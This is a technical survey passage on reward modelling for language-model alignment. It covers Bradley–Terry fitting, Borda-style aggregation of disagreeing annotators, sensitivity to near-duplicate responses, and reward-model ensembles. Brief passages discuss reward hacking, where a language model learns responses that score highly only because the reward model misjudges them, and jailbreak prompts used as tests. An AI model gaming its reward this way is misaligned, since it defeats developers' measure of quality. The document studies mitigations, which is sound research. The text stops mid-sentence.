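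*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) isolates the effect of the prompt by scoring the same responses under two versions that differ only in a demographic attribute. Responses written for the "white" version scored 0.331 points higher under that version than under the "black" one. Responses written for the "black" version also scored higher under the "white" one, but by only 0.153 points. If changing the prompt only added a constant to every score, the two increases would be equal. The shared part of the increase cannot affect which response wins for a given prompt, but the difference between the two increases can, because it gives a relative advantage to responses written for the version of the prompt being used.

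Developers can determine the offset by collecting other data, such as absolute ratings. A loss that compares rewards with these ratings penalises any shift away from them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained matched models with and without each prompt's average rating as a target. On held-out prompts, the larger model trained with the target selected responses rated 0.12 points higher than those its counterpart selected. Yet it correctly ordered slightly fewer pairs of responses to the same prompt, 75.3 per cent against 76.1. The model that selected lower-rated responses would therefore have scored higher on the usual accuracy benchmarks. Sun and colleagues suggest asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, which would leave only one free constant for the whole dataset. They argue that such pairs tend to differ more in quality and so are easier to judge. Eisenstein, Nagpal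 and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, instead add a penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero, so that they can combine several models.

### From choice frequency to strength of preference

Within one prompt, the offset cancels and only the gaps remain. To read a gap as showing how much better one response is, one needs an argument with five premises:

1. Each response has a fixed value to the evaluator, and choices reflect that value with random error.
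2. The error has the same distribution for every pair.
3. That distribution is logistic.
4. The fitted rewards reproduce how often people would really choose each response.
5. A gap measured in units of choice error is the kind of strength that should guide training.

Economists and psychologists have good evidence that people choose more consistently when the gap between two options is larger, as random-utility models predict. These models treat each choice as the result of a fixed value plus noise. People identify the brighter of two lights or the louder of two sounds more reliably when the difference is larger, which Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, describe as perhaps one of the most robust facts in psychology. The pattern also holds for tastes. In a 1951 experiment, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee estimated utilities from bets that people accepted about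 half the time. In choices not used for the estimates, people picked the option with higher utility more often as the estimated gap grew. Choice frequency is therefore evidence of strength of preference, and a reward fitted to frequencies is more than an arbitrary numbering of a ranking.

But the exact numbers depend on how the noise is distributed. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues stress that choices alone reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about that distribution. Suppose a person's perceived advantage of A over B is +1 four times in five and −9 otherwise. The person chooses A in 80 per cent of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry fitting would score A 1.4 points above B, although A's average advantage is −1. This can't happen if the noise is symmetric, but choice data can't confirm the symmetry, because they don't include the size of each perceived advantage. Response times can help,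 since people tend to decide faster when the gap between the options is large.

The assumption of equal noise also fails in a more ordinary case, when two responses are nearly identical. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare removing an obvious spelling error with replacing dangerous medical advice by accurate information. People would choose the improved response nearly every time in both cases, so Bradley–Terry would treat the improvements as equally important. Win rates that are all close to 1 could still imply very different gaps, since 0.99 means 4.6 points and 0.99999 means 11.5. But telling such rates apart takes many judgements, because a response that wins only 99 per cent of comparisons still has a 37 per cent chance of winning a hundred in a row.

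The two responses in the spelling example differ by one misspelt word and share almost everything that could cause error, so most of the noise cancels and a trivial advantage wins reliably. If the clean version beats a third response 60 per cent of the time and the misspelt version beats it 59 per cent of the time, Bradley–Terry implies a reward gap of 0.04 between the two versions and a win rate of 51 per cent for the clean one. But people comparing the two directly would still pick the clean one almost always, so no single set of rewards can fit both results.

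The table above shows that the choice between logistic and Gaussian noise matters little at moderate win rates but a lot at extreme ones. The gap at 0.9 is about five times the gap at 0.6 with either kind of noise, but the gap at 0.999 is 17 times the gap at 0.6 with logistic noise and 12 times with Gaussian noise. Whitfill and Slocum report that the amounts people say they would pay for a better response are more peaked than a logistic distribution and have thinner tails. This is weaker evidence against logistic noise than it seems, because those amounts also vary with how much the responses in each pair differ, whereas the Bradley–Terry assumption concerns only the noise around each pair's own gap.

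### One label per pair

Most datasets contain no choice frequencies, so the premise that fitted rewards reproduce the true frequencies is hard to satisfy in practice. Sun and colleagues contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. Its 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, so each model took part in more than 26,000 on average. In a typical reward dataset, each response appears in only one comparison, which is too few to estimate a separate score for every response.

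A single choice between two responses looks like a win rate of 100 per cent, whose log-odds are infinite. Kaufmann and colleagues note that fitting such labels without restraint could push the score gaps towards infinity. The gaps stay finite because a neural network tends to give similar responses similar scores. If people split over many similar pairs, the network can't fit every label and learns a moderate gap instead. Sun and colleagues prove that this process recovers true reward differences under suitable smoothness conditions and with enough data. Their proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry assumptions hold, so it resolves the worry about sparse labels but not the worries about noise.

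Generalisation also changes what a reward gap means. Suppose annotators with an answer key always choose a correct mathematical proof over one with a subtle mistake. A reward model that can't detect such mistakes can't distinguish the winners from the losers, so the best it can do is give them similar rewards. The small gap then reflects the model's uncertainty, even though the annotators' preference was strong and unanimous.

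### Evidence on confidence and strength

If reward gaps are log-odds, they should at least predict how often a reward model is right. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested this on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that asks a reward model to find the best of four responses. They converted the four rewards into probabilities with the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, and compared these probabilities with the success rates. Models with better-matched probabilities also tended to be more accurate. This relation was strongest for safety and for spotting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that confidence predicts correctness less well in the latter tasks because a small slip can ruin an otherwise good answer. The benchmark only designates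 one response as best, so these results test a model's confidence but not whether it matches how strongly people prefer that response.

Strength of preference is harder to test because nobody knows the true utilities of real responses. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore began with simulated data, where they could correlate the true utility gaps with the fitted ones. Standard Bradley–Terry models did clearly better than chance, even when the simulated evaluators made no errors. Without errors, repeating the same comparison would give no information about strength, so the models must have inferred it by reconciling many comparisons between related items.

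Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a human preference dataset with four annotations for each pair of responses. They trained the models to give larger gaps to pairs with a stronger preference, and tried several signals of that strength. Using agreement among the four annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 percentage points over plain Bradley–Terry training. Using the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised it by 0.6 points, which was within the range of chance, and using response times did not help. The gain from agreement indicates that ordinary training had missed some information about choice frequencies. It does not establish that frequencies measure importance, and labels with only two grades are too coarse to settle the matter. Whitfill and Slocum's payment data allow a more direct comparison. Rewards trained on the payment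 amounts predicted those amounts with 56 per cent less squared error than rewards trained on choices.

### What training does with the gaps

Errors in the size of a gap would do little harm if training used only the order of the rewards. Sun and colleagues argue that order is indeed enough, because an increasing transformation of the rewards leaves the best response in first place. That is correct when a developer samples several responses and keeps the top one, but not when training includes the usual drift penalty. For each prompt, the best possible policy (the probabilities with which the language model gives each response) is then

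$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

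The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* maximizes the objective. A prompt offset multiplies the numerator of π* and Z(x) by the same factor, which cancels.

An increasing transformation of the rewards can change the best policy. If three responses start with equal probability and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy with β = 1 gives the third a probability of 67 per cent. Changing the rewards to 0, 1 and 5 keeps the order and raises that probability to 98 per cent.

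With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the policy giving one response rather than another by the odds that people prefer the first to the second. Wang and colleagues consider two responses that beat a good reference answer 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time. Training on the raw rewards multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by about ten, although a person might see little difference. If the noise were Gaussian, with rewards scaled to match Bradley–Terry at a 60 per cent win rate, the factor would be 3.4. The choice of noise distribution therefore has a large effect on the trained model, though it is hard to test using moderate win rates.

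Gap sizes also matter across prompts, where no offset is involved. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so improving one answer can make another worse. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 validation examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on choices without a separate reward model, and found that the loss had risen on 27 per cent of them. Training can trade off such changes well only if a one-point gap on a medical question matters as much as a one-point gap on a request for a poem. The noise in people's choices does not guarantee this.

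Some training methods discard part of this information. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes how group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt and standardises their rewards. This removes the prompt offset and preserves the relative spacing of the responses, but it also gives each prompt its own unit. With only two responses, rewards of 0 and 0.1 have the same effect as rewards of 0 and 10.

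## One reward from many people's comparisons

Most preference datasets pool the choices of many people, and the standard loss does not depend on who made each choice. If these people want different things, a single set of rewards usually cannot reproduce their pooled win rates, even when each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Training still finds the rewards that fit best, which implicitly applies some rule for settling the disagreement.

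### The rule is Borda's

Take one prompt, and let D(z) be the share of response z among the responses drawn for comparison. Let P(y ≻ z) be the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers y to z. The Borda score of y is its average win rate against a random draw:

$$B(y) = \sum_z D(z)\, P(y \succ z)$$

Suppose that annotators compare independent draws from D, that data are unlimited, that every response can receive any reward whatever, and that the loss has a finite minimum. The fitted rewards then put the responses in the order of their Borda scores. To prove this, note that at the minimum the slope of the loss with respect to each r(y) is zero, which works out as

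$$\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) = \sum_z D(z)\,P(y \succ z) = B(y)$$

The left side is f(r(y)), where f(t) = Σ D(z) σ(t − r(z)). This function is the same for every response and always increases with t, so a response has a higher reward exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The proof does not assume that anybody's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did Lester Ford in 1957. In 2009, Anderson and colleagues stated the link to Borda's rule in roughly this form. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF, with a small penalty on large rewards that guarantees a finite minimum. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that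 direct preference optimisation raises the probabilities of responses in the same order.

### A majority favourite that loses

Suppose 55 people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45 rank them B, C, A. Everyone chooses consistently, and the three responses appear equally often.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
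| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.45 | 0 | – | 0.45 | −0.99 |

A beats each rival by 55 to 45, but B has more wins in total and so a higher reward. The fitted rewards imply that people would choose B over A 63 per cent of the time, but the actual figure is 45 per cent. The error arises because a higher reward for B better fits B's unanimous victory over C. Without C, A has the higher reward, by 0.20, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

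Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a similar example with five people and three colours, and argue that a language model should return the colour that the majority puts first. Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how strongly people feel. If each step down a ranking lowers everyone's utility by the same amount, B has the highest average utility. But suppose A, B and C have utilities of 10, 1 and 0 for the 55, and 0, 2 and 1 for the 45. The averages are 5.5 for A, 1.45 for B and 0.45 for C. Every majority agrees with this order, yet the fitted rewards still put B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that this can happen.

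### How much each person counts

Adding people's scores requires a common unit, so the fit must contain one somewhere. Siththaranjan and colleagues locate it by rewriting the Borda score as an average over people. For people who always choose the response they like better,

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\big[F_i(u_i(y))\big]$$

where u_i(y) is person i's utility for y and F_i turns it into a percentile, the share of sampled responses that person i likes no better than y. The comparison between persons is therefore that overtaking one per cent of the sampled responses is worth the same to everybody. It makes no difference whether those responses were almost as good or far worse. This is a normalisation, like rescaling everyone's scores to run from 0 to 1, and the sampled responses serve as its reference set.

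When people choose with some noise, each person's percentile gives way to that person's own average win rate:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\sum_z D(z)\,\sigma\Big(\frac{u_i(y)-u_i(z)}{b_i}\Big)\Big]$$

Here b_i is the width of person i's choice noise. Noise pulls a person's win rates towards one half, so people who choose more consistently have more influence. The careful evaluator described earlier acts on a one-unit preference 88 per cent of the time, and the hasty one 62 per cent. If the careful one prefers y by one unit and the hasty one prefers z by one unit, y wins 63 per cent of their pooled comparisons. The careful evaluator's rate is 38 points from an even split and the hasty one's is 12, so the careful one counts about three times as much. Nobody can choose their favourite more than 100 per cent of the time, so once a person almost always chooses it, neither more care nor stronger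 feeling adds much influence.

Even a change in noise that affects everyone equally can reverse the order of two responses. Shirali and colleagues consider two equally common types of user and three equally common responses. One type's utilities for the responses are 6, 1 and 4, and the other's are 3, 9 and 4. With noise of width 1 the first response gets the highest reward, and with noise of width 2 the second does. The utilities are the same in both cases, and the second response has the highest average.

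### Win rates do not reveal average utility

Suppose we grant that people's utilities share a unit and that everyone chooses with the same noise. Pooled comparisons still do not show which of two responses has the higher average utility. Let 65 per cent of people prefer y to z by 2 points and 35 per cent prefer z by 8. Then y wins

$$0.65\,\sigma(2) + 0.35\,\sigma(-8) \approx 0.573$$

of comparisons, although the average gap is 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 8 = −1.5. A population in which everyone prefers y by 0.29 points produces the same win rate. The fit puts y ahead by 0.29 in both cases. The logistic function is nearly flat at large gaps, so the minority's win rate for y would be close to zero whether they preferred z by 4 points or by 8.

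*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no other algorithm can solve this problem from the same data. Even with only two annotators, two responses and exact win rates, any estimate of the average rewards can be wrong by an arbitrarily large amount. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) constructs a population in which a small minority values one response highly and the others not at all, while the majority gets a little from every response except that one. With the right group sizes, each response wins half its comparisons against any other. The minority's favourite has the highest average utility, but the data would look the same if any other response had taken its place. The paper uses this case to bound the worst possible loss of utility, called distortion, and the argument depends on each person answering only one question.

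Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the practical risk with an imaginary chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. For the low-income minority, knowing about the grant may determine whether they can afford college. Each comparison counts as one vote, whether it reflects a mild preference or an urgent need, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

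Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards do rank responses by average utility if people's utilities scatter around the average in the same way for each response and independently across responses. Random lapses might scatter utilities this way, but differences in values probably don't, because someone who likes one long answer will tend to like other long answers too.

The same pooling occurs when one dataset combines different criteria. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one, and how often its rewards matched annotators' choices of the more helpful answer to ordinary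 prompts.

| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The mix of comparisons in the dataset, rather than anyone's decision, set the rate at which the combined model trades helpfulness against safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose fitting a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, so that a wide range indicates a conflict. In one version of the method, ranking responses by the bottom of the range cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. This cautious rule is much like taking a minimum, so it compares levels across the two criteria. Those levels come from the method's modelling assumptions and not from the annotators, because adding a constant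 to every helpfulness score would leave all the comparisons unchanged.

### The case for broad acceptability

A developer might still want Borda's rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that it favours responses that compare well with many alternatives and penalises those that some people love and others reject. In the example with 55 and 45 people, 45 people rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so B is a reasonable compromise if one model has to serve everyone. The cap on each person's influence also has some merit, since Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

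The usual objection is that such a rule rewards blandness. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups judging summaries:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda score, because it wins 50.3 per cent of comparisons with each of the others. One can defend that result as a compromise between groups 1 and 2, but it is harder to defend making "broadly acceptable" depend on which responses happen to be in the dataset.

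### Near-duplicate responses

In the example with 55 and 45 people, everyone ranks C directly below B, so C could be a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Adding this inferior copy makes B win. Voting theorists call such options clones, and Borda's rule is known to be sensitive to them.

Adding an exact copy of a response can also change which response gets the highest reward. In Shirali and colleagues' example with two types of user, the first response narrowly loses to the second, winning 49.8 per cent of their comparisons. Against the third response, the first wins 57.5 per cent of comparisons and the second only 52.0. Raising the third response's share of the sampled responses from 2 to 4 per cent moves the highest reward from the second response to the first. Adding one exact copy of the third response would be enough to cause this reversal, and collecting more comparisons would not undo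 it. Developers usually sample responses from a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another, so the mix it produces partly determines whose preferences prevail.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard fit is not robust to near-duplicates, and demonstrate this with the prompt "Describe Paris". They used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions and to play three types of annotator who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average reward on the original dataset, but descriptions about art had the highest after they added near-duplicates. They present this as one deliberately chosen case, so it does not show how common the problem is.

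Their remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. It then multiplies the loss for each comparison by both responses' weights. Suppose the space is a square and three responses sit at its corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. A fourth response added at (0.9, 1), close to the third, takes most of the third's weight. Together the two have 0.42, compared with 0.375 for the third alone, and the other weights barely change. With this weighting, the fitted rewards follow a weighted Borda score, and in the Paris test they stayed roughly the same when the near-duplicates were added.

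This in effect replaces an accidental reference set with a fixed one. Someone still has to choose the fixed set. Halpern and colleagues point out that the weights depend on how one represents responses as points, measures distance and sets the boundaries of the space.

Shirali and colleagues looked for the same sensitivity in real opinions, using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as options and estimated utilities for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda's rule put the third answer first, although each group ranked it second or third, and moderately changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the winner. "Not at all likely" had the highest average estimated utility. Those utilities came from a model of choice, so the survey is better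 evidence that the Borda order is unstable than that the average is right.

### When the reward overrules everyone

Borda's rule at least respects unanimity. If everyone prefers y to z, then y gets the higher score, because each person ranks y above z and above every response they rank below z. But this guarantee assumes that each response's reward can be set independently, whereas a real reward model computes all its rewards from shared parameters.

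Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study rewards that are weighted sums of a response's features. They prove that for Bradley–Terry and a wide class of other convex losses, the best-fitting reward can rank z above y even when every annotator prefers y. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, extend the result to polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and to neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width.

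An example based on theirs shows the mechanism with a single annotator. Each response has two features, and the annotator's utility is half the first plus the second:

| Response | Features | Annotator's utility | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | −0.09 |

If the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, the best Bradley–Terry fit has weights of about 0.998 and 0.055. Nearly all the weight goes to the first feature because that most reduces the loss on A's two wins, where the features differ greatly. C and B differ only slightly, so their comparison has little effect on the loss, and the fit gets it wrong. With several annotators, the weights need no explicit limit. When people disagree about a pair, a large reward gap in either direction increases the loss, which restrains the weights in a similar way.

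These proofs construct particular cases, so they do not show how often trained reward models contradict a unanimous preference. Large groups of annotators rarely agree completely. Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A response could get a higher reward than one that is both more helpful and less harmful. They also prove that, under suitable assumptions, weighted-sum rewards respect unanimous preferences if the feature differences between compared responses have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions. This result, like the problem of near-duplicates, suggests choosing the comparisons more carefully.

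### Majority labels and Copeland's rule

Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this changes the voting rule. Each pairwise win rate becomes 0 or 1, so a response's average win rate is the share of rivals it beats by majority. Ranking responses by this share is Copeland's rule. In the example with 55 and 45 people, A now beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first.

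Keeping only the majority's choice for each pair of responses looks like harmless data cleaning, but it can therefore change which response the model learns to give. It also removes the vote margins, the data's only indication of how strong the preferences were, so a vote of 51 to 49 looks the same as one of 99 to 1. It doesn't restore unanimity, the requirement that a response everyone prefers to another gets the higher reward. Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only majority preferences and must produce a weighted-sum reward can violate this requirement.

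This distinction helps reconcile some conflicting descriptions of RLHF. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) likens training a reward model to finding Copeland winners, which is accurate for majority labels but not for raw votes. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows pairwise majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison. As with majority labels, each pair's recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, but the "majority" is one person, who may disagree with most others. A developer who wants a particular voting rule can also change the loss. *Differential Voting* (2026) develops losses intended to reproduce Copeland's rule or Kemeny's, which picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise preferences.

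### Leaderboards

Public rankings of language models have the same problem. Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts, fits a single Bradley–Terry score to each model. Gölz and colleagues observe that this is effectively a Borda ranking of models by users with different tastes and tasks. A model that most users prefer to every rival can therefore fail to rank first. As in the spelling-mistake example, a developer might also raise a model's rank by entering a slightly worse version of it, if users reliably prefer the original.

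The proof of the Borda result requires every option to face the same mix of rivals, but the leaderboard Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. If all users shared one set of utilities, the Bradley–Terry fit would correct for the strength of each model's opponents. When users disagree, no single set of strengths exists, and the ranking depends on which pairs the site shows. Gölz and colleagues prove that under some ways of choosing pairs, the top-ranked model's average utility can be lower than another model's by an arbitrarily large factor.

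## Combining several reward models

Developers often train several reward models instead of one. Some train near-copies on the same comparisons, hoping that each will make different mistakes. Others train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmlessness, because they want a language model that is good at both. Near-copies all estimate the same quantity, but helpfulness and harmlessness are different aims, so the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for a given gain in the other.

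### Rules for estimates of one quantity

Researchers call a set of near-copies an ensemble, and use it mainly against reward hacking, in which a language model learns to give responses that score highly only because the reward model misjudges them. If one of five reward models overrates a bad response, the other four may bring the combined score down. The simplest rule takes the mean r̄ of the k rewards. More cautious rules take the median or the minimum, or subtract a penalty for disagreement:

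$$\bar r(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

The sum divided by k is the variance of the rewards, and λ sets its weight. The right λ depends on the unit of reward, because doubling every reward doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation instead avoids this problem. Taking the minimum has a similar effect. If the errors of five models follow a bell curve, the lowest of the five rewards is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean.

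All these rules need the models to share a unit, which is roughly true if they learn from the same comparisons with the same loss. They differ in whether they also need a shared zero. As explained earlier, the Bradley–Terry loss lets each model add its own constant to all its rewards for a prompt. Suppose three models score two responses to one prompt like this:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
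|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The next table shows which response wins under each rule, first with these scores and then after two offset changes that no one could detect from comparison data.

| Rule | Original scores | Model 3 minus 5 | Model 1 plus 5, model 2 minus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | A | A | A |
| Minimum | A | B | A |
| Median | A | A | B |
| Mean minus half the variance | A | B | A |

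The mean always picks A, because the offsets add the same amount to A's mean and to B's. The minimum and the median compare levels, so it is no surprise that offsets can change them. The variance penalty looks safer, since it measures only disagreement, but offsets change the amount of disagreement differently for different responses. If model i has offset c_i, then

$$\mathrm{Var}_i(r_i + c_i) = \mathrm{Var}_i(r_i) + \mathrm{Var}_i(c_i) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_i(r_i, c_i)$$

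The second term is the same for both responses, but the covariance differs. Model 3 already scored A lower than the other models did, so lowering its scores by 5 increases the disagreement about A from 2 points to 7. It scored B higher than the others, so the disagreement about B increases only from 2 points to 3.

If the offsets are far enough apart, the minimum always comes from the model with the lowest offset, so the ensemble ranks the responses exactly as that model does. Which model has the lowest offset on a given prompt is an accident of training.

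Eisenstein and colleagues call the median and the minimum "meaningless" when models choose different constants, and fix the constants by adding a penalty to the loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+)+r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

Here η is a small positive number. Adding c to both rewards doesn't change the first term, but it changes the sum s in the second to s + 2c, so the loss is lowest when c = −s/2 and the two rewards average zero. For every model in the ensemble, a reward of 1 then means "one point better than the average of the responses that annotators compared for this prompt". This makes it possible to take a median or minimum across the models within one prompt. Rewards still aren't comparable between prompts, because the two responses average zero whether both are excellent or both are terrible.

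### Early evidence on ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran the first systematic test of ensembles in RLHF, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained much smaller reward models on its choices for 46,000 prompts. In some runs, they first flipped 25 per cent of the labels to imitate human disagreement. The five models in each ensemble started from the same pretrained network and saw the same data. They differed only in the random seed, which set the output layer's initial weights and the order of the examples.

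In one set of tests, Coste and colleagues sampled up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined reward. With flipped labels, the gold score of the chosen response eventually fell as the number of samples grew, both for single models and for the mean of five. It didn't fall when the rewards were combined using the minimum or the variance penalty. The paper reports improvements over single models of about 30 per cent without flipped labels and about 75 per cent with them. These figures are hard to interpret, because a percentage needs a true zero and a gold reward trained on comparisons has none. Win rates are more informative. With flipped labels and reward models of 44 million parameters, responses chosen by the ensembles beat those chosen by single models in about 58 per cent of cases under each of the three combination rules.

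The rules differed more when the researchers used the rewards to train a language model. With the smallest reward models, the language model trained on the mean won 50.8 per cent of comparisons with those trained on single rewards. The figure was 57.9 per cent for the minimum and 59.0 per cent for the variance penalty. The cautious rules still needed a small drift penalty to prevent reward hacking completely. A single reward model needed a drift penalty twenty times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

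Coste and colleagues describe no step that centres or rescales the five models' rewards before combining them. Their cautious rules worked anyway, so the models' offsets probably did not differ much. That is plausible for models with the same starting network and data, but it was lucky and can't be relied on in other designs.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and varied the models more. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On familiar data, the 25 performed almost equally well. At the largest size, their accuracy at predicting which of two summaries people preferred averaged 71.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 new responses, they disagreed more than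 half the time.

This greater variety helped. In a summarisation task, the researchers sampled many summaries, kept the one with the highest reward, and used a larger reward model to compare it with an ordinary summary. The high-reward summary won 85.3 per cent of the time with a single reward model, 87.3 per cent with the mean of five models that shared their pretraining, and 90 per cent with the mean of five pretrained separately. The rule for combining rewards mattered less than which models were combined, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. Coste and colleagues had found more benefit in cautious rules, but their flipped labels and shared starting network may explain the difference. Together, the two studies give no strong reason to prefer a rule that needs comparable reward levels across models over one that does not.

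### Errors that every member shares

No rule for combining scores can remove a mistake that all the reward models make. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for such mistakes in language models trained with the ensembles. About 8 per cent of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, and annotators did not favour them. After training, roughly half of all responses were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used individually. Summaries doubled in length when training rewarded quality. When it rewarded factual accuracy, they became short and left out numbers, since a summary with little information contains few errors. The reward models gave similar scores in all these cases, so penalising disagreement did not prevent the mistakes.

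*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for the mean. Suppose a developer draws n reward models independently from some training process. As n grows, the language model that is best under their mean reward approaches the true quality of the one that is best under the process's average reward. The expected gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it. If the process is right on average, the language model approaches the ideal one. But if every run tends to overrate lists, the average does too, and adding reward models only makes that preference more stable.

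More recent experiments have tried ensembles whose members were trained on different data. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, fitting a reward model and training the language model, with a gold model in place of annotators. They compared using the newest reward model alone, combining it with the earlier ones, and fitting a new model to all the comparisons so far. With reward models of 70 million parameters, the mean across all rounds' models was not significantly better than the newest one. With 160 million parameters, the mean and the minimum both improved considerably, and by the fourth round they came close to pooling the comparisons, which worked best overall.

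Wolf and colleagues attribute the success of pooling to the larger training set. Pooling also gives a single scale, because one model is fitted to all the comparisons, but their experiment does not isolate this advantage. Separate reward models from different rounds learn from responses of different quality, so there is less reason for their units and zero points to agree.

### Reading a sum as "good on every property"

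When reward models serve different aims, agreement between them is no longer a sign of accuracy. The usual way to combine them is a weighted sum of the raw rewards. Wang and colleagues object that it lets an excellent score on one property make up for a poor score on another. They propose adding transformed rewards instead:

$$u(x,y) = \sum_{i} \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

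where r_i^ref is the reward that model i gives to a reference response. The formula follows from a definition of the goal. Call a response "good" on a property if an annotator would prefer it to the reference. Suppose the aim is to make the language model sample as the original model would if it could only give good responses, so that each response's probability is proportional to its original probability times its chance p of being good. As shown earlier, training on a reward u with β = 1 multiplies each response's original probability by e^u, up to a constant. The two match if u = log p, and the Bradley–Terry model says that p = σ(r − r^ref).

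The transformation limits the reward for improving responses that are already good. In the earlier example of two responses that beat the reference 99 and 99.9 per cent of the time, it reduces the factor of ten to 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

The other effect appears when rewards are added. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the references for two properties 90 per cent of the time each with one that does so 45 and 99 per cent of the time:

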